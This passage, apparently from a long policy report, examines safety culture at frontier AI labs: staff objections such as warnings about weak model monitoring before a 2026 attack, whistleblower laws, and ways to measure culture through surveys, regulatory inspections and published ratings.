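| 2023 | The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman | Yes | Microsoft's offer to hire everyone |
| 2023–24 | Too little computing power for OpenAI's superalignment team | No, by staff accounts | None known |
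| 2024 | OpenAI's exit agreements | Yes | Press coverage |
| 2025 | OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control | Partly; the nonprofit kept control but the restructuring went ahead | Two attorneys general |
| 2026 | Poor monitoring of OpenAI's newest models in tests | No, until after the Hugging Face attack | Launch schedule, against the change |
| 2026 | Google's classified work for the Pentagon | No, by press reports | The Pentagon, against the change |
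| 2026 | Greg Brockman's planned $25 million political donation | Yes | Political backlash against AI |
| 2026 | OpenAI's resistance to state regulation | Partly; it backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California | Regulation already looked likely |

The failure over monitoring may be the most serious of these. The House Democrats, citing the New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives' answer was that quick testing was necessary to meet the release dates. Constantin reported that OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from the lawmakers on 31 August without mentioning those warnings. If the account is accurate, staff raised the danger with the right people before the attack, and those people put the schedule first.

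Staff seem to win more often when the dispute is public and the company can give way without delaying a product. A company gives up little by dropping a donation or a harsh contract term. The warnings about monitoring came privately from two people, and acting on them would have slowed the tests. This comparison is biased because outsiders rarely hear about private objections that succeed.

Wiblin's discussion of Anthropic's draft federal AI bill also suggests a limit. Under the draft, the federal government could halt training only if the commerce secretary convinced one court that the danger was imminent, and an order would expire after 45 days. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. As Wiblin understood the revision, states still couldn't halt training, the power he cared about most.

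Hirschman's work suggests a problem with relying on staff to object. The members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses its most effective critics. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. If 20 of a lab's 100 researchers are willing to object and ten of those resign, the share falls from 20% to 11%, and anyone who objects next has fewer allies. Wiblin wants staff to object and sometimes to quit, but quitting can weaken later objections.

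A lab can sometimes replace the critics it loses. Balesni and Korbak joined OpenAI after publishing their 2025 paper, so the earlier departures had not put off every new critic. People who leave can also keep objecting from outside. Fortune reported that in 2025 Kokotajlo and other former employees asked California's attorney general, who has legal powers that no employee has, to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Resignations probably do the most damage when critics leave one at a time without explaining why.

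### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate when employees who work on the most serious safety risks report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority to act. The danger must be "catastrophic", a threshold Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects these employees when they report that the company has violated it.

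The law would not cover many of the complaints in this record, such as Hitzig's worry about advertising. It would have protected an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack only if they reasonably believed the attack could lead to harm on the scale the law requires. The law also doesn't list journalists or private evaluators such as METR among the people to whom staff can safely report, so it may offer little help to someone in Korbak's position. Most other states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's protection is broader.

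Federal law has a similar gap. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend this standard to AI companies and stop them from forcing disputes into private arbitration. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. He has also proposed adding nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill.

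Congress could also weaken existing protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that a House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that by December one of the package's sponsors was rewriting the main safety bill to override only less stringent state laws. Whether SB 53's protections for staff survive may depend on the final wording.

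These laws and bills protect people from punishment, but they can't make an executive act on a warning. Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished the two employees who warned about monitoring. They needed a way to take the warning to someone who wasn't responsible for meeting the launch date and who could stop the tests.

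## Whether outsiders can measure a lab's culture

The public learned how OpenAI weighed safety against its schedule only after the attack on Hugging Face, months after the two employees who warned its executives about poor monitoring had found out. An outsider who could measure the lab's culture might have known sooner. Older industries have been trying to measure culture for decades, mostly by asking workers what they think and comparing the answers with accident records.

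### What safety climate surveys predict

In a safety climate survey, workers rate how much they agree with statements about their workplace, such as "managers act quickly when someone reports a hazard." Researchers then check whether workers or teams with better scores have fewer accidents.

Michael Christian and colleagues pooled the results of many such studies in *Workplace Safety* (2009). A team's shared view of safety correlated with its accidents and injuries at about −0.39. For individual workers' views, the correlation was only about −0.14. If both measures follow bell curves, then of two teams picked at random, the one with the better shared view of safety would have the lower accident rate about 63% of the time. For two individual workers, the figure is about 54%.

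So a survey is useful to a regulator who oversees hundreds of teams, but it's a weak basis for judging any one of them. The gap between the two correlations also suggests that researchers should survey teams within a lab separately. A company-wide average could look healthy even if the team that runs dangerous evaluations has learned to keep quiet.

*Safety at Work* (2011), by Jennifer Nahrgang and colleagues, combined 203 samples covering about 186,000 workers. In most of the industries studied, a supportive environment, including safety climate, leadership and support from colleagues, explained more of the differences in safety than other resources such as workers' knowledge or autonomy did. This gives some reason to expect climate to matter at AI labs too, although the studies were mostly about injuries to workers, and a lab's worst accidents would mainly hurt other people.

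Another problem is that a poor safety climate may be a result of accidents rather than their cause. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), by Jeremy Beus and colleagues, compared studies that measured climate before injuries with studies that measured it afterwards, and found that injuries predicted an organisation's later climate better than climate predicted later injuries. People who have just seen a colleague get hurt will probably think less of their employer's precautions. Similarly, a survey of OpenAI's staff in September 2026 would partly have measured their reaction to what happened in July. The same survey in May would have been more useful as a warning, if staff had known enough to be worried.

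Beus and colleagues also found that, of the parts of safety climate they examined, workers' view of management's commitment to safety most reliably predicted injuries. If a lab's staff had time for only a few questions, the ones to ask would be about how they see management's commitment to safety.

### The survey on Snorre A

On 28 November 2004, gas began escaping from a well beneath Snorre A, a Statoil oil platform in the Norwegian North Sea. It rose through the water around the platform, where a spark could have ignited it. Most of the 216 people on board left by helicopter. The rest stayed and pumped heavy drilling fluid into the well until they brought it under control the next day. Nobody died, but Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority considered it one of the most serious incidents ever in the country's offshore industry. Its investigators found failures in planning, risk assessment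 and management, and many breaches of the rules.

Statoil had surveyed the safety culture on its Snorre A platform before the blowout there. Stian Antonsen's *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?* (2009) compares that survey with the investigations that followed the blowout. The survey gave a far more favourable picture, and anyone relying on it would have had little reason to worry about the platform.

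The workers may have answered honestly. Once a crew accepts a shortcut, as NASA's engineers accepted damaged O-rings, its members will say in good faith that they follow procedures. A questionnaire records only the opinions people know they have, so it misses the deepest of Schein's three levels of culture, the assumptions people hold without noticing. At an AI lab, staff who regard fixing problems after launch as normal might sincerely agree that safety comes first.

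The investigators may have erred in the other direction. They knew that the well had blown out, and almost any workplace looks careless to someone searching it for the causes of a disaster. The platform's culture could have been somewhere between the two accounts. Even so, the survey failed to identify a dangerous workplace before the accident, which is what an outsider would most want it to do.

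### How supervisors assess culture

Supervisors of nuclear plants and banks use more than questionnaires to assess culture. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. When they find a fault, they also record what kind of behaviour contributed to it, such as a rushed decision or a failure to fix a known problem. If a plant's performance gets bad enough, the commission expects an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture and sends its own team to check. The team interviews staff, runs focus groups, watches people work and reads the plant's records.

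The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave culture more weight after a near miss at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. Signs of the leak had been visible for years. The commission's method therefore starts with a physical fault and works back to the habits that allowed it, so managers can't dismiss the findings as opinion.

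Since the early 2010s, the Dutch central bank has employed psychologists to study how the boards of banks and insurers make decisions. They read minutes, send out questionnaires, interview directors individually and sit in on board meetings, where they can see who speaks and whether anyone challenges the chief executive. If a director says in an interview that colleagues welcome disagreement, but nobody disagrees during a three-hour meeting, the supervisor can ask why.

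People behave better when a supervisor is in the room, and two psychologists could interpret the same silence differently. It is also hard to show that these assessments have prevented any failures, because a bank that survived might have done so without them. But both supervisors can compare what people say with what they do, which a survey can't. The law gives them the access they need to do this, while METR's team at Anthropic has access only by invitation.

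### Marks for a published policy

Most people who rate AI labs have to work from public material. Stelling and colleagues, who looked at the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies, gave each one a score for culture. They marked the frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, one of which was governance. Culture counted for 10% of the governance score and so for 2.5% of the total. It was the average of three marks:

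- tone from the top, meaning whether the framework expresses a strong commitment to managing risk
- risk culture, which covers practices such as training and safety drills
- speak-up culture, meaning whether staff can report problems and object without fear of punishment.

Anthropic, for example, got 50% for tone because its policy stated clearly that the company needed to manage AI's risks, and 50% for risk culture because security training was compulsory. It got 90% for speak-up culture because it promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and no contracts that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public. The three marks average 63%, which contributed about 6 points to Anthropic's governance score of 49% and less than 2 points to its overall score of 34%. These scores are for the version of the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

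Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on the risk culture criterion. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, because it promised regular drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger.

These marks measure what companies wrote in one document, so a company gets credit for promising drills even if it never holds them, and no credit for drills it runs but doesn't mention. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies that do more than they publish and overrate those that don't follow through. Their example of overrating is xAI, which has the second-highest culture score of the 12 companies, at 58%. It had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which labs usually report them.

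A lab could also easily improve its score without changing anything at the company. If it copied the best passage on each culture criterion from its competitors, it would score 50%, 75% and 90% on the three criteria. The average, 72%, is higher than any company's actual score. Kroll and colleagues list symbolic compliance and easily gamed standards among the hazards that recur in past disasters, and this kind of rating could encourage both.

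A score can fall for equally superficial reasons. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three councils that oversaw its safety decisions, and a later version referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The company lost marks for this on another governance criterion. The same people may still be making the safety decisions, though outsiders now know less about who they are.

### A panel's judgement

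The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, published a broader rating in July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and could consider news reports and research as well as policies. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+ and xAI an F.

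None of the six areas is culture. The closest is governance and accountability.

| Lab | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Culture score (Stelling and colleagues) | Governance and accountability (Future of Life Institute) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% | B |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% | C− |
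| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | D+ |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% | F |

The two ratings put Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the same order but disagree sharply about xAI. xAI's framework makes several good promises, but the panel found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. Since a framework is only useful if somebody carries it out, the panel's grade is probably the better guide to xAI's culture.

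Meta is the most instructive case because a rater could reach three different conclusions about it, depending on whether she read its framework, read its whistleblowing policy or looked at what happened to a critic. Of the three, what happened to the critic is the best evidence of culture. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework no marks on speaking up. The Future of Life Institute considers the whistleblowing policy reasonable but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

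The panel's grades also have weaknesses. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute doesn't publish their individual grades, so outsiders can't check how far they agreed. The institute wants the index to put pressure on companies, which is a reasonable aim but gives it a stake in the results. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face attack, the autumn's pauses or OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. Together, these events probably revealed more about labs' cultures than anything in the previous year.

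Ratings like these also depend on what companies choose to disclose, and they may be disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much developers publish about their main models. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. The researchers had added indicators and companies, so part of the fall may come from a harder test.

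### Nobody has surveyed the staff

The Future of Life Institute sent a survey to companies rather than to their staff. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) contains the survey's 34 questions, 16 of which are about whistleblowing policies. Five of the nine companies completed it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI was among the four that didn't respond. A company can answer accurately that it has a reporting channel without knowing, or wanting to say, whether its staff are afraid to use it.

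No public survey of safety climate among a frontier lab's staff seems to exist. Petitions, resignation letters and anonymous interviews are poor substitutes because they include only people who chose to come forward.

A voluntary survey could have the same problem. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, 1,000 of them answer, and 800 of those say they would feel safe raising a concern. The survey result would be 80%, but the figure for all employees could be anywhere from 16% to 96%, depending on how many of the 4,000 who didn't answer feel safe. The people most afraid of retaliation have the strongest reason not to answer, particularly if the lab runs the survey itself.

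### What the law asks for

European rules mention culture directly. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and they can show they comply by signing a code of practice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to Meta.

In the code's safety chapter, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The code gives some examples of what would indicate one: staff can challenge decisions about risk, their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, they actively use internal reporting channels and someone acts on the reports, and anonymous surveys find them comfortable raising concerns.

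That list is better than those most ratings use, because several items describe what people do. But the items are examples, so a lab can meet the commitment in other ways, and it doesn't have to publish the results of any survey it runs. The EU's AI Office can ask these companies for information, and gained the power to fine them in August 2026. It would be well placed to compare the labs' surveys if it persuaded them to ask the same questions.

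American states have concentrated on documents and incidents. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks, explain how they use outside assessors, and summarise for the state their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It doesn't require an independent audit, but developers must give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns and share the reports with the company's directors at least every quarter. From 2027, the state's attorney general will publish anonymised information each year about the reports the state receives under the law's whistleblower provisions.

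An auditing law like the one OpenAI supported in California in 2026 could let outsiders see more of this, but how much an auditor learned about culture would depend on what the law covered. An auditor who checks whether a lab followed its framework needs to see test results, safeguard reports and records of who approved a release. Those records would show that a required review took place, but they might not show that the reviewer had two days for a job that needed ten or kept an objection to herself.

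Labs have tended to prefer narrow audits of whether they followed their procedures. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. To learn about culture, an auditor would also need the log of staff concerns, messages about past incidents, and private interviews with people whom managers hadn't selected.

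### Signs that are hard to fake

An outsider would learn more from some of a lab's records than from any of its policies, because those records are hard to improve without changing how the lab behaves. The lab could publish most of these records without revealing how its models work.

The most useful record would be a list of the safety concerns that staff had raised, with the date of each, who answered it and what changed. The number of concerns would be a poor way to judge a lab, though. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of hospital nursing teams found that better-led teams had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because their members felt safer reporting mistakes. A lab with 200 concerns on its list may likewise be healthier than one with five. The share of concerns that led to a change can also mislead. If a lab acted on 95 out of 100 concerns, the other five might still be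 the only ones that would have delayed a launch.

Delayed launches are harder to fake, as long as someone recorded the planned date and the reason for the delay at the time. Without that record, a lab could schedule a model for May, knowing it won't be ready until June, and later call the extra month caution. A lack of delays isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a lab that looks for problems early in training may fix them before they threaten the launch date. A careless lab that finds the same problems in the last week may have to delay.

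Outsiders can see some of the turnover among safety staff because researchers announce their moves online. To interpret it, they would need to compare it with turnover in the rest of the company and find out why people left. Rivals also try to hire contented researchers, and unhappy ones may stay until their shares vest. The numbers are also small. In a team of 20, two extra resignations raise the yearly rate from 10% to 20%. If a lab breaks up the team, as OpenAI did with its superalignment researchers, there is no longer an obvious group to count.

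Finally, an outsider can ask who is able to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute couldn't establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt one independently of its executives. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Written authority helps, but it would be more convincing to learn that a fairly junior employee had stopped something expensive and was still at the lab a year later with her career prospects unharmed.

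A lab with no such story could test itself with an unannounced drill, sending a realistic false alert to the people on duty and measuring how long they took to stop a training run and how many managers they had to ask. Staff might guess that it was a drill, and stopping work for an hour is much easier than holding back a product for a month. The lab would also learn little about releases if the people on duty had no authority over them. But a drill would have been a good test for the kind of failure that followed OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026.
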